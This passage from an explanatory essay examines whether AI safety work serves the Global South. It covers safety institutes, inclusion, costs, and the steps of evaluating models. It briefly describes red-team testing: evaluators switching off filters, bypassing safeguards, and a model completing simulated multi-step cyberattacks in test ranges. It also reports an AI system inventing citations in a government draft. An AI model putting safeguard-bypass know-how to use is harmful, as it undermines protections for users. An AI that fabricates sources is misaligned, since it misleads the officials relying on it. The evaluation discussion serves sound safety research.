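# AI Safety and the Global South: Does Safety Work Serve All Countries Equally?

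## AI safety work, the global South and inclusive innovation: the basic terms

AI safety work is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through error or misuse. Governments of rich countries founded the first public bodies for this work, and companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. People use these models almost everywhere, but in very unequal numbers. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than half of people use AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Governments and researchers now disagree about whether safety work protects people in Nairobi or Bridgetown as well as it protects people in London. They often use the same words for different things.

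### What AI safety work consists of

Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, a commentary for the Washington think tank Brookings, describes AI safety as the research, strategies and policies that aim to make AI systems reliable, keep them in line with human values and prevent serious harm. Bengio and colleagues sort the possible harms of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, by their source: malicious use, such as fraud or cyberattacks; malfunctions, which range from unreliability to a loss of human control; and broad effects on jobs and human autonomy. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Okolo's definition is wider and includes algorithmic bias, which Bengio and colleagues dropped from the 2026 edition of their report.

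Much AI safety work is research into how models behave and why they fail. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Incident response means noticing, reporting and repairing failures once a system is in use. Rules, from company policies to statutes, determine who must do any of this work.

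Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices real help in developing biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. Incidents can also be much more ordinary. In April 2026, South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy and promptly withdrew it because it contained citations that an AI system had made up. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) adds that the draft had proposed new bodies, including a safety research institute.

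A model's safeguards do not automatically work everywhere the model is used. Developers train and test safeguards on text, so they have less material for a low-resource language, which has little machine-readable text however many people speak it. A company can monitor a model that it runs on its own servers, but anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. Cai and Guan point out that such models are free to download but expensive to use, because running and adapting them requires specialised chips and engineers.

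An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests AI models and develops testing methods. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) traces the idea to the summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Companies that had previously only briefed officials on the risks of their models committed there to independent testing. Britain set up an institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which had tested five models by June 2024.

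Other governments set up bodies with similar names but different designs. The United States put its institute inside a standards agency and in 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. The European Union's AI Office can enforce the EU's AI Act, whereas the British institute has no regulatory powers, so it can find a fault in a model but cannot order the company to fix it. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes to share testing resources and findings.

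### Which countries belong to the Global South

India launched its AI safety institute in January 2025. Okolo calls it the first in the "Global Majority", a term some authors prefer to "Global South". This is true only if Singapore is not counted, because Singapore had designated its institute by mid-2024 and Okolo's own list of Global Majority regions includes Southeast Asia.

The term "Global South" usually refers loosely to the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Okolo defines it mainly by region. Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, define it by position in the AI industry, as the countries outside the core of the AI supply chain and of rule-making. They see large differences among these countries. The choice of definition matters little for Rwanda but a good deal for the cases below.

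China is a large Asian country that champions developing-country causes at the United Nations, where it promoted a 2024 resolution on building AI capacity. On Cai and Guan's definition it still falls outside the South. They treat it, with the United States, as one of the two leading producers of AI models, and as a power to whose rules other countries adapt. This seems right for questions about who builds and tests models, where China is a supplier to the South. (Cai and Guan describe Chinese diplomacy warmly. Their country indicators, which come mostly from outside indices, deserve more trust than that part of their account.)

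Singapore is rich and ranks seventh in the world on the Government AI Readiness Index, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights. Cai and Guan still include it in their account of the global South because it turns general principles into testing tools that its neighbours can use. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and near-universal internet access, but the Emirates still depend on foreign partners for chips and foundation models. Cai and Guan call the two Gulf states "capital-driven hub states" and concede that they are not traditional examples of the South.

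Everyone counts India as part of the global South, yet it has a public AI programme of about $1.25 billion with more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. At the same time, roughly a third of its people are offline. Fiji fits the term more easily because it has no separate national AI strategy and relies on outsiders for nearly all its AI technology.

Singapore and the Gulf states are not part of the global South if it is defined by income, but they belong in it with India if it is defined by a lack of control over chips and frontier models. Neither definition is wrong, and for most purposes the term can simply mean "developing countries", as long as a claim about the South also names the countries it is based on.

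The table sets out some of the differences that Cai and Guan record.

| Country | AI readiness rank | Data centres | What it needs from outside | Approach to rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 7 | 68 | Frontier models | Voluntary regional guidance and testing tools |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 57 | Chips, foundation models, some cloud services | Its own strategy, pursued through investment and partnerships |
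| India | 27 | 296 | Advanced chips, frontier models | Its own rules, tied to public services and development |
| Rwanda | 74 | 3 | Computing power, project funding | National policy centred on health, farming and education |
| Fiji | 108 | No figure | Nearly all AI technology | Regional and UN frameworks |

Countries in the global South differ in their policy preferences as much as in their resources. Many African governments treat AI policy as part of development policy and resist narrowing it to the safety of frontier models, partly because compliance costs could hurt local firms. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) favours non-binding guidance because a uniform binding law would probably fail in its weakest member state. India and Brazil want to write their own rules. Small island states tend to borrow templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies, which saves money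 but may leave them with laws they cannot enforce.

Cai and Guan use these patterns to sort countries into four types: development-first, rule-balancing, sovereignty-shaping and external-embedding. They argue that rule-balancing and sovereignty-shaping countries are markedly more capable than the others, but their own figures do not support this. Mexico, a sovereignty-shaping country, ranks 77th for readiness, below Kenya and Rwanda, which are development-first. Uruguay belongs to the supposedly weakest type but ranks 55th, ahead of South Africa. The types are more useful as descriptions of strategy than as levels of ability, and Cai and Guan say that their capability tiers depend considerably on estimates.

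None of these indicators measures whether a country can test an AI model. Egypt earned a perfect score for policy capability in the readiness index, but it ranks 86th for innovation and has about 13 data centres. A good rank is therefore weak evidence of capacity for safety work. Capacity here means the staff, computing power, data, money and institutions that a country can put to a task.

### Inclusive innovation and its ladder

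In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to computing power and data. Development studies covers this kind of concern under the term "inclusive innovation". *Inclusive Innovation* (Heeks, Amalia and colleagues, 2013) defines it as the means by which new goods and services are developed for or by people whom mainstream development has left out, above all the billions on the lowest incomes. Older views of innovation tended to equate development with general economic growth. Inclusive innovation is also judged by whether excluded groups benefit from the new goods and services and help to shape them.

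Scholars disagree about how much inclusion the label requires. Heeks and colleagues arranged the competing answers as a ladder of six rungs, each more demanding than the one below. Here are the rungs in order, with Kenya as the example for AI safety:

1. Intention: the innovator means to serve the excluded group. A company declares that its safeguards are for all its users, Kenyans included.
2. Consumption: the group can obtain, afford and use the result. A Kenyan ministry has the staff and computers to run a free safety-testing tool, and does run it.
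3. Impact: the group's lives improve. Safeguards reduce the number of Kenyans who lose money to AI-assisted fraud.
4. Process: members of the group take part in the making. Kenyan researchers help to design the tests that a model must pass.
5. Structure: the institutions behind the innovation are themselves inclusive. Kenyans hold lasting power in the bodies that decide what to test and who pays for it.
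6. Post-structure: the ideas and language behind the innovation include the group. Kenyan views of what counts as harm carry weight before anyone writes a test.

Two of the ladder's rungs have steps of their own. Impact can be absolute, or it can be relative, which requires the excluded group to gain more than people who were already included. Participation in the process can come early, at invention, or late, at distribution, and its depth ranges from being informed to being consulted, collaborating and having control. For example, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Brazil all nominated members of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, but this counts as consultation because the panel gave only technical feedback and the writing team had full discretion over the content.

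Heeks and colleagues observe that someone who stands on one rung of the ladder of inclusive innovation will not accept anything lower as truly inclusive. Many disagreements about AI safety follow this pattern. A developer points to safeguards that work in Kenya, a critic asks who designed the tests, and both may be right. Okolo argues from the top rung that the dominant discussion of AI safety reflects a distinctly Western framework of knowledge. Real examples are scarcer near the top of the ladder, and Heeks and colleagues acknowledge that the highest rungs may be more aspiration than reality.

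The ladder comes from the development literature, with goods such as mobile phones in mind, and it fits safety imperfectly. If a test in London stops a model from helping somebody make a biological weapon, people in Fiji are safer without having adopted anything. A country can also reach a higher rung while missing a lower one, as when its government holds a seat in an international forum but safeguards still fail in its people's languages. Inclusion also seldom reaches a whole group. Heeks and colleagues warn that those who take part may be a small and better-off subset, so the participation of a few officials or professors from a capital city is weak evidence that a country's poorer citizens have any say.

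### Chronology, 2023–2026

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. The earlier meetings listed here belong to a series of summits that national governments host. The UN's own track began in August 2025, when General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities and report each year to the Global Dialogue, which UN News (2025) describes as a shared forum for governments, industry, civil society and scientists. The panel had three months to complete its first report, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building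 inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

- November 2023, Bletchley Park: the United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, from which the idea of AI safety institutes emerges.
- May 2024, Seoul: South Korea and the United Kingdom hold the second summit, where governments agree to form the international network of AI safety institutes.
- February 2025, Paris: France hosts the AI Action Summit.
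- February 2026, New Delhi: India hosts the AI Impact Summit, the first of the series in a developing country.
- July 2026, Geneva: the UN holds the first Global Dialogue, and the UN Scientific Panel presents a preliminary report, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) records.
- November 2026, Bridgetown: Barbados and the UN hold a Special Summit on AI Safety, which ends with a call for more investment in the Global South's AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

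## The argument that every country should benefit from AI safety

At the close of the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that all countries should get the chance to develop, test and use AI in the way that suits them, as Xinhua reported. Researchers, think tanks and youth groups have defended similar views. They seldom set out their reasoning in full, but most rely on some version of this argument:

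1. AI risks cross borders.
2. Countries that use models built elsewhere bear risks that they did not create.
3. The countries with the fewest means to detect and absorb harm are the most exposed to it.
4. Countries can share much safety knowledge without using it up.
5. People who must live with a set of rules should have a say in them.

Therefore, every country should benefit from AI safety work and have some part in directing it.

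### How well the premises hold up

The easiest premise to defend is that AI risks cross borders. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and other young activists from the group Encode, compares AI with the Chinese milk scandal of 2008. Infant formula contaminated with melamine affected the health of more than 300,000 children, and 24 countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia imposed bans.

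Governments would find it harder to keep out a dangerous AI model than a physical product such as milk powder. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, point out that people can get round a national block with a virtual private network, and that even China's firewall does not stop everyone. A government could try to restrict the computing that runs the model instead, but it would struggle to identify the right data centres, which might be abroad anyway. Many AI harms are still local, however. If a bank in Manila uses a biased program to judge loan applications, the victims and the regulator who could stop it are both in Manila.

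The premise about imported risk needs more qualification. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that developing countries are compelled to adopt systems designed for other societies, because a few countries hold most of the computing power, data and expertise. "Compelled" is a little strong, since governments and firms also choose foreign models because they are useful, and someone who accepts a benefit normally accepts some risk with it. The premise is strongest when the victims had no choice and no benefit, as with a pandemic that somebody started with a model's help. Some of the blame is also local. Abungu and colleagues cite concerns about AI surveillance of journalists and politicians in Uganda and Zimbabwe, where local officials decide whom to watch.

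Abungu and colleagues suggest that poorer countries would suffer more because of weak state institutions, economies that depend on cheap labour, recurring armed conflict and high trust in technology. They wrote in December 2024 that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. This is probably an overstatement, since Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data.

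A single incident can certainly weigh heavily on a smaller state. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a commentary for Brookings, recall the ransomware attack of 2022 that hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. They present it as a cyberattack of the kind that AI could make more frequent or severe. (Another of their figures cannot be right. They put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, which would make the whole African economy less than half the size of Kenya's.)

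However, AI use is still low in much of the South, and people who rarely use AI run less risk of following bad advice from a chatbot. The premise is therefore more convincing about the damage a given failure would do than about total harm today.

The idea that countries can share safety knowledge without using it up comes from the economics of public goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) starts by classifying goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its supplier can stop people from using it. A public good, such as a stable climate, is neither rivalrous nor excludable. Fish in the open ocean are rivalrous but not excludable, while an academic journal is a "club good", excludable but not rivalrous.

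A published method for testing models is a public good, because officials in Kigali can use it without leaving less for officials in London. Results that a group of institutes keeps to itself are a club good. Specialised chips and evaluators' working hours are private goods, and a published method is not much use to a country that can't afford them. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety work is hard to separate from work that makes models more powerful, which gives governments a reason to withhold it.

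Public goods are usually undersupplied. A company pays for its own safety measures but everyone benefits, so each company and country is tempted to leave the work to others. Blomquist and colleagues take an exception from the economist Mancur Olson, the "privileged group", which gains so much from a public good that it will supply the good even if no one else contributes. The United States and Britain may do a lot of safety work for entirely selfish reasons and protect the rest of the world in the process.

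This benefits poorer countries, but only for some hazards. Britain has a strong reason to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but much less reason to test whether it gives safe medical advice in Kinyarwanda.

The last premise, that people should have a say in rules that affect them, is the only purely moral one. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a count in which 118 of the 193 UN member states had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. Few people would call this ideal. But the premise does not settle how much say people should have, which could range from being consulted to holding a veto. It also concerns people, whereas seats in international bodies go to governments, and journalists gain little when a government that spies on them has a seat.

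### Protection, checking and a say

Advocates often treat three demands as one, although any one can be met without the others. The first is for equal protection, meaning that safety work reduces harm as much in one country as in another. The second is for each country to be equally able to check for itself whether a model is safe. The third is for an equal say over the rules.

The safeguards against biological weapons that companies added to their AI models in 2025 give Fijians some protection too. But Fiji did not run the tests, cannot check the safeguards itself, and had no say in what the companies did about the results.

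Singapore can test AI systems through its safety institute, but it imports its frontier models. According to *From Divide to Delivery*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing are writing most of the rules. If a tester in Singapore finds a dangerous flaw in an American model, people in Singapore remain exposed until its developer chooses to fix it.

Barbados helped set the agenda at the Bridgetown summit, although it is a small state that depends on models built and tested elsewhere. Even this influence is limited, because the summit's Call to Action is a non-binding request for governments and companies to act.

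Mottley considers safety and inclusion inseparable. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on the summit, says she argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Taken literally, this is false, as the example of Fiji shows. But it is partly right, because a country that cannot check AI systems has to rely on the developer's claims and may not notice when a safeguard fails in local conditions. At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for stronger national capacity to test whether AI systems work safely in local settings.

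If the ability to check matters mainly because it protects countries, they do not all need the same ability. Podar and colleagues use aviation as a model because common international standards make flying safer for every country involved. Barbados does not need to be able to certify a new airliner itself, as long as it has access to a check it has good reason to trust, which a neighbour or a regional body could provide.

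A country can delegate safety testing more easily than its say over the rules. Officials may trust a foreign laboratory to test competently but still think it is testing for the wrong things. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) warns that governance measures made without African perspectives may not address the continent's safety problems. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposed treaty, likewise lists legitimate decision-making as a separate aim, alongside reducing risks and distributing benefits.

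### What rich countries would gain

Much of the case for including the South appeals to the interests of the North. The clearest version is by Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post for the research organisation GovAI that appeared shortly before the Bletchley summit of 2023. Adan makes several points:

- Capabilities spread. AI development gets cheaper and technical knowledge leaks out, so many more countries will eventually have abilities that only a few have now.
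- One weak link can be enough. If a single country fails to prevent the publication of software that is useful for designing biological weapons, everyone is in danger. Such software needs relatively little computing power, so people in many countries may already be able to build it.
- Governments are more likely to stick to an agreement that they helped to shape.
- Governments that are left out may turn to a rival coalition. China had just announced an AI study group within BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies.
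- Southern countries have useful expertise, partly because many of them do the data gathering and labelling on which AI companies rely, and partly because they have met problems that are less common in rich countries.

Podar and colleagues find an example of such expertise in sub-Saharan Africa, where mobile banking spread early. Policymakers there have already had to devise responses to the new kinds of fraud and opaque pricing it brought.

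The obvious reply is that small groups agree faster. Adan accepts this, and also that a small group's rules can spread later. For example, plans for a global minimum tax on companies began in the G20 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and more than 130 countries eventually backed them.

Against this, Adan cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which major economies negotiated without most of the world. In Adan's view, both seem to have faltered because exclusion bred mistrust. This is weak evidence, because both lost crucial support inside the rich world when France walked out of the investment talks in 1998 and the European Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Podar and colleagues make a similar point about legitimacy using the UN's migration compact, but the best-known country to withdraw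 from it was the United States, which had not been excluded.

The tax example is more instructive because the G20, the small group that started the tax talks, includes India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as well as rich countries. Speed is a decent reason to begin with a few governments, as long as some of them are from the Global South and the others can join before the terms are fixed.

Another objection is that only the states that host leading developers need to coordinate. As Adan concedes, this is largely true for frontier models today, because responsible rules in the United States and China would cover most of the companies that matter. It becomes less true as capabilities spread. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review essay on AI governance, suggests that the strongest argument for involving more countries is that it makes governance more effective, since bad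 actors can move or hide their location, as they do in terrorism and cybercrime.

Podar and colleagues also expect AI companies to exploit weak rules, as waste exporters once did. In the 1980s and 1990s, firms in rich countries shipped toxic waste to countries with weak environmental laws, until governments agreed on the Basel Convention to control the trade. The comparison fits some activities better than others. A company could easily try out an unfinished product in a poorly regulated market, but it could not easily move a frontier laboratory to a country that lacks the necessary chips, electricity and engineers.

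Self-interest alone does not give rich countries enough reason to make AI safety benefit every country. It gives them good reason to involve India or Brazil, which have many engineers and may build powerful systems of their own. It gives them less reason to care about Fiji, except perhaps as a vote at the UN or a possible weak link. And it gives them little reason to address harms that stay in the South, such as fraud against people in Nairobi, which does not endanger anyone in London.

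### The case from justice

Abungu and colleagues write for people who care about the Global South for its own sake. Their paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada is about "highly capable AI", meaning systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as humans. In 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They foresee six dangers for the South: a harsher economy, deadlier armed conflict, more durable authoritarian rule, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death caused by systems with goals their makers did not intend.

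The economic danger is that AI could make labour less important. Many developing countries have grown by selling cheap labour, first in factories and then in call centres and IT services. Companies in rich countries could automate this work and bring it home. The developing countries would then lose export income, and the gains would go mostly to the countries that own the technology. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, cites estimates that automation could eliminate up to 60% of jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030.

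The moral claim is that it is unfair for one group to collect most of the profit while another carries much of the risk. Abungu and colleagues consider mass deaths in the South particularly unjust if they are caused by a technology that the North developed and that mainly benefits the North. The moral claim applies to Fiji as well as India because it does not depend on what a country can offer in return.

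The six dangers are forecasts, and some are much more speculative than others. They also do not all support the same remedy. Testing a model will not save jobs at a call centre in Manila, for example, and a worker who loses a job there has a better claim to compensation or retraining than to a share in safety research. Human extinction, the worst outcome that Abungu and colleagues consider, would not harm the South more than anywhere else. The argument from justice is strongest for harms such as manipulation and the misuse of AI in armed conflict, where better safeguards might help and poorer countries have fewer defences of their own.

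Abungu and colleagues want Southern governments to act rather than rely on the generosity of rich countries. They propose that these governments appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, write policies for it, and form coalitions that can press companies and Western governments while the technology is still under development. Blomquist and colleagues warn that if everyone treats AI safety as a collective responsibility, the companies and states that build the most powerful systems may escape some of the blame. A fair arrangement would benefit every country without requiring every country to contribute equally.

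### Whether poor countries can afford it

A finance minister might agree with all of this and still prefer to spend the money on clinics. Wiaterek and colleagues have an answer for the minister. They argue that safety and security are conditions of lasting innovation, because they prevent expensive failures, build public trust and attract investors. (Adan co-wrote this piece as well as the GovAI post, so the two are not independent. Brookings also discloses that Google is one of its donors, and states that donations did not influence the findings.)

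Wiaterek and colleagues give M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, as one example. They say that its institutional backing and robust security reassured users and so led to widespread adoption. Podar and colleagues cite research that M-PESA lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty. But Wiaterek and colleagues do not show how much of its success came from security and how much from convenience. They also say that public trust in AI is already high in the Global Majority, which weakens their argument, because a government does not need safety work to persuade people to use AI if they already trust it. A better reason for safety work would be that some of this trust may be misplaced.

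Their other main example is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. Wiaterek and colleagues say it illustrates how ignoring local risks can lead to massive failure. Some of the history supports this view. According to The Diplomat (2011), the builder modeled the plant on Yugoslavia's Krško plant, despite the two countries' different weather and geography, and put it less than 10 miles from an active volcano and within 25 miles of three geological faults. President Corazon Aquino mothballed it on April 30, 1986, four days after the Chernobyl disaster. The stated reasons were safety concerns and funding irregularities, according to Inquirer's *Mothballed plant cost $2.3 billion*.

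The irregularities were serious. According to VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, an anti-graft court ruled in 2012 that a broker, Disini, had received an "ill-gotten" commission of $50.6 million from the American contractors. An American court had earlier dismissed the Philippine government's suit for bribery and overpricing. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, calls the site dangerous but says Aquino's decision was purely political, because people closely associated the plant with the fallen dictator Ferdinand Marcos. The group's opinion carries some weight because it would presumably have liked safety to be the real reason.

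Bataan therefore supports a narrower lesson than the one Wiaterek and colleagues draw. An honest survey of the site in the 1970s, by people with no stake in the contract, might have saved the Philippines a fortune. That is a good argument for cheap, independent checks before a big purchase, but a failed project is weak evidence that safety spending enables innovation in general. Bataan also supports the other side of the debate, because a poor country borrowed heavily for a prestigious technology that it could not use. The Los Angeles Times' *$2.1 Billion Nuclear Plant, Never Used* put the plant at the core of the country's debt crisis in 1986, and Filipinos did not finish paying for it until 2007.

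Grigorian (2026) raises a similar concern in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the Center for Global Development. Public debt is already high across much of the developing world, so governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies, and they often measure the full cost of these policies badly. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's, governments with tight budgets may have to choose between taking on more fiscal risk now and sharing in AI-driven growth later.

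Grigorian criticizes industrial policy, not safety testing, and thinks developing countries can still gain by improving governance and helping businesses use AI. So the fiscal argument does not refute Wiaterek and colleagues. It does suggest that safety spending in a poor country should be small and pay for itself fairly soon, which is a reasonable standard for them to meet.

In most developing countries, a national laboratory for testing frontier models would probably fail this standard, but a few specialists who test what ministries are about to buy might well meet it. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* puts public procurement in low- and middle-income countries at about $5.4 trillion a year, or 13% of GDP on average. AI is still a small part of this, but officials already worry about how to judge AI products, and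 technology procurement has a long record of failed projects and dependence on single vendors. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) takes a compatible view, arguing that developing countries don't need to build giant models but must adapt the tools they import to local languages, institutions and needs.

Poorer countries can leave most of the more expensive work of testing frontier models to countries that have their own reasons to pay for it. They would then depend on those countries to share what they learn.

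### Whether safety rules hold back development

Safety rules can also slow the adoption of AI in poor countries. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said in August 2026 that the risk of falling behind on AI was "most profound" in developing economies (Xinhua, *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies*, 2026). If AI helps doctors screen patients and farmers plan for the weather, as the World Bank believes, people go without that help whenever a rule delays it. Wiaterek and colleagues are too quick to treat the conflict between safety and innovation as a matter of framing.

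The size of the conflict depends on who has to obey the rule. If California requires a frontier developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, a start-up in Lagos pays nothing. But if every AI developer must obtain a licence, a small local company cannot spread the cost over millions of customers as a large foreign one can, so the licence may protect the companies that already dominate the market. Okolo and Raji describe a 2023 Kenyan bill to license robotics and AI, and report critics' fears that its narrow approach and weak enforcement could hinder innovation. They also report concerns that rules copied from the EU may not suit the economies or enforcement capacity of the countries that copy them.

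Restrictions on sharing AI technology are the hardest case. They may reduce the danger of misuse everywhere, but poorer countries lose access to tools they cannot build themselves. Adan warns that a framework focused on the spread of dangerous technology may look to these countries like an obstacle to economic development. Blomquist and colleagues similarly want to ensure that safety requirements do not unduly limit the use of AI to fight poverty.

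These are good objections to particular rules, but not to safety work in general, much of which imposes no rules on anyone in the South. They also give poorer countries a further reason to want a say in the rules, because their officials and firms are likely to notice burdens that a drafter in Brussels would miss. Having a say does not guarantee good rules, though, since the licensing bill that worried Kenyan innovators was Kenya's own.

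## What it takes to test an AI model for safety

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) concludes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. This is the Panel's judgement, not a measurement, as the executive summary gives no count of these countries. The judgement is believable because a safety evaluation has eight steps and a government can get stuck at any of them. Somebody has to choose a harm, get access to the model, write the tests, draw out the model's real ability, run the tests, grade the answers, interpret the result and act on it.

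Suppose a health ministry wants to put a chatbot into public clinics in a country whose patients speak ten languages. The country has no AI safety institute to help. The ministry wants to know how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice, and whether it does so more often in some languages. This evaluation is modest compared with testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and parts of it are easier for the ministry than for an institute in London.

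### Choosing the harm

"Dangerous advice" is too vague to test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, explains that evaluators have to work out how a harm would happen and then turn that into specific questions they can test. For the clinics, they might test how often the chatbot recommends a dose that could injure a child, or how often it tells someone with stroke symptoms to wait until morning.

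The testing requires doctors who know which mistakes kill people locally, and the ministry has them. The UN Scientific Panel similarly notes that existing safeguards may not fit an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might involve mobile money and local languages. The ministry also needs someone who knows how chatbots tend to fail, and it is more likely to lack that person. A doctor who has never tried to make a chatbot fail may only think of questions that it answers well.

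Some harms are much harder to specify. To find out whether a model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, evaluators may need virologists, classified data and people skilled at bypassing safeguards. Thurnherr and colleagues caution against overstating the need for security clearances, because much of this work can test non-sensitive skills, such as troubleshooting a laboratory method. But it still requires virologists, and a small country probably needs them more for other work.

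### Getting access to the model

AI developers largely decide what outsiders can see. According to the UN Scientific Panel, the companies being evaluated design most of the evaluation methods, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Drug and aircraft makers face independent assessment to a common standard, but the Panel thinks assurance of AI safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

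Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that the Panel warns about developers assessing themselves, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its own claims about AI capabilities. This is a fair complaint about the Panel's method, but it also supports the Panel's warning, since even a UN body could not find enough evidence from elsewhere.

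*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. The table also includes the public interface, which is the only access most governments have.

| Access | What a tester can do | What the tester can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts to the released product and read the answers | How the product treats ordinary users | Dangers before release, and what the model could do without its safeguards |
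| Black-box, under agreement | Query the model before release, and sometimes switch off filters, read its reasoning or use a version without safety training | Roughly what the model can do, and how much the filters block | Failures that are too rare or too well hidden for prompts to find |
| Grey-box, under agreement | Also see some internal states and the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on chosen data | More accurate failure rates, and abilities that safety training had suppressed | Much of what happens inside the model |
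| White-box | See and alter all the internal states, and change how the model learns | Dangerous abilities that prompts miss entirely, and internal signs of dishonesty | The developer's training data and its own test results, unless it shares them |

A company can give evaluators white-box access without handing over the model's weights (its trained parameters), by having them work on its premises or through a controlled interface. The health ministry would need nobody's permission to examine an open-weight model. With enough chips and engineers, it could examine one more deeply than most outside evaluators can examine a closed model. It would also have more to test, because users might retrain the model for harmful purposes. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that when users can do this, evaluators need to be able to do it too.

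Charnock and colleagues see testing through the public interface as a poor substitute for access before release. Safeguards hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may stop a tester from collecting enough answers. They are right if the goal is to find out what a determined attacker could get out of a model. The ministry, however, should test the finished product with its safeguards, because that is what its patients will encounter. The UN Scientific Panel likewise wants evaluators to judge the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, and not the model alone.

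A ministry without an institute is most likely to fail when it seeks deeper access. Companies worry that outsiders could use such access to work out how a model is built, or leak ways round its filters. They also have to assign staff to look after each group of testers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as secure reading rooms, screened personnel and confidentiality agreements. That may be true when a company deals with a few established evaluators, but a ministry with no secure premises and no record in the field would be asking for a lot of trust.

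Testers also need information and time. METR, a non-profit evaluator, once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. A new evaluator would therefore need to have its tests ready before it starts.

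The EU code does not fully solve this. It requires "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues believe that black-box access with minimal information would meet its lowest standard.

### Writing the tests

The simplest way to test a model is to download a benchmark, a standard set of questions with a scoring method. But developers train models on public text, which can include the benchmark, and a model that has memorised the answers may do much worse on similar questions that are new to it. The UN Scientific Panel reports that evaluators increasingly keep their test questions private for this reason.

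This makes sense for the evaluators but creates a problem for everyone else, because the free tests available to a ministry are the most likely to have leaked, while institutes and companies own the better ones.

Benchmarks also become too easy. The Panel reports that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. The same thing happens to much more elaborate tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network in one range and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in the other. AISI later found that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in six out of ten attempts and the industrial one in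 three out of ten.

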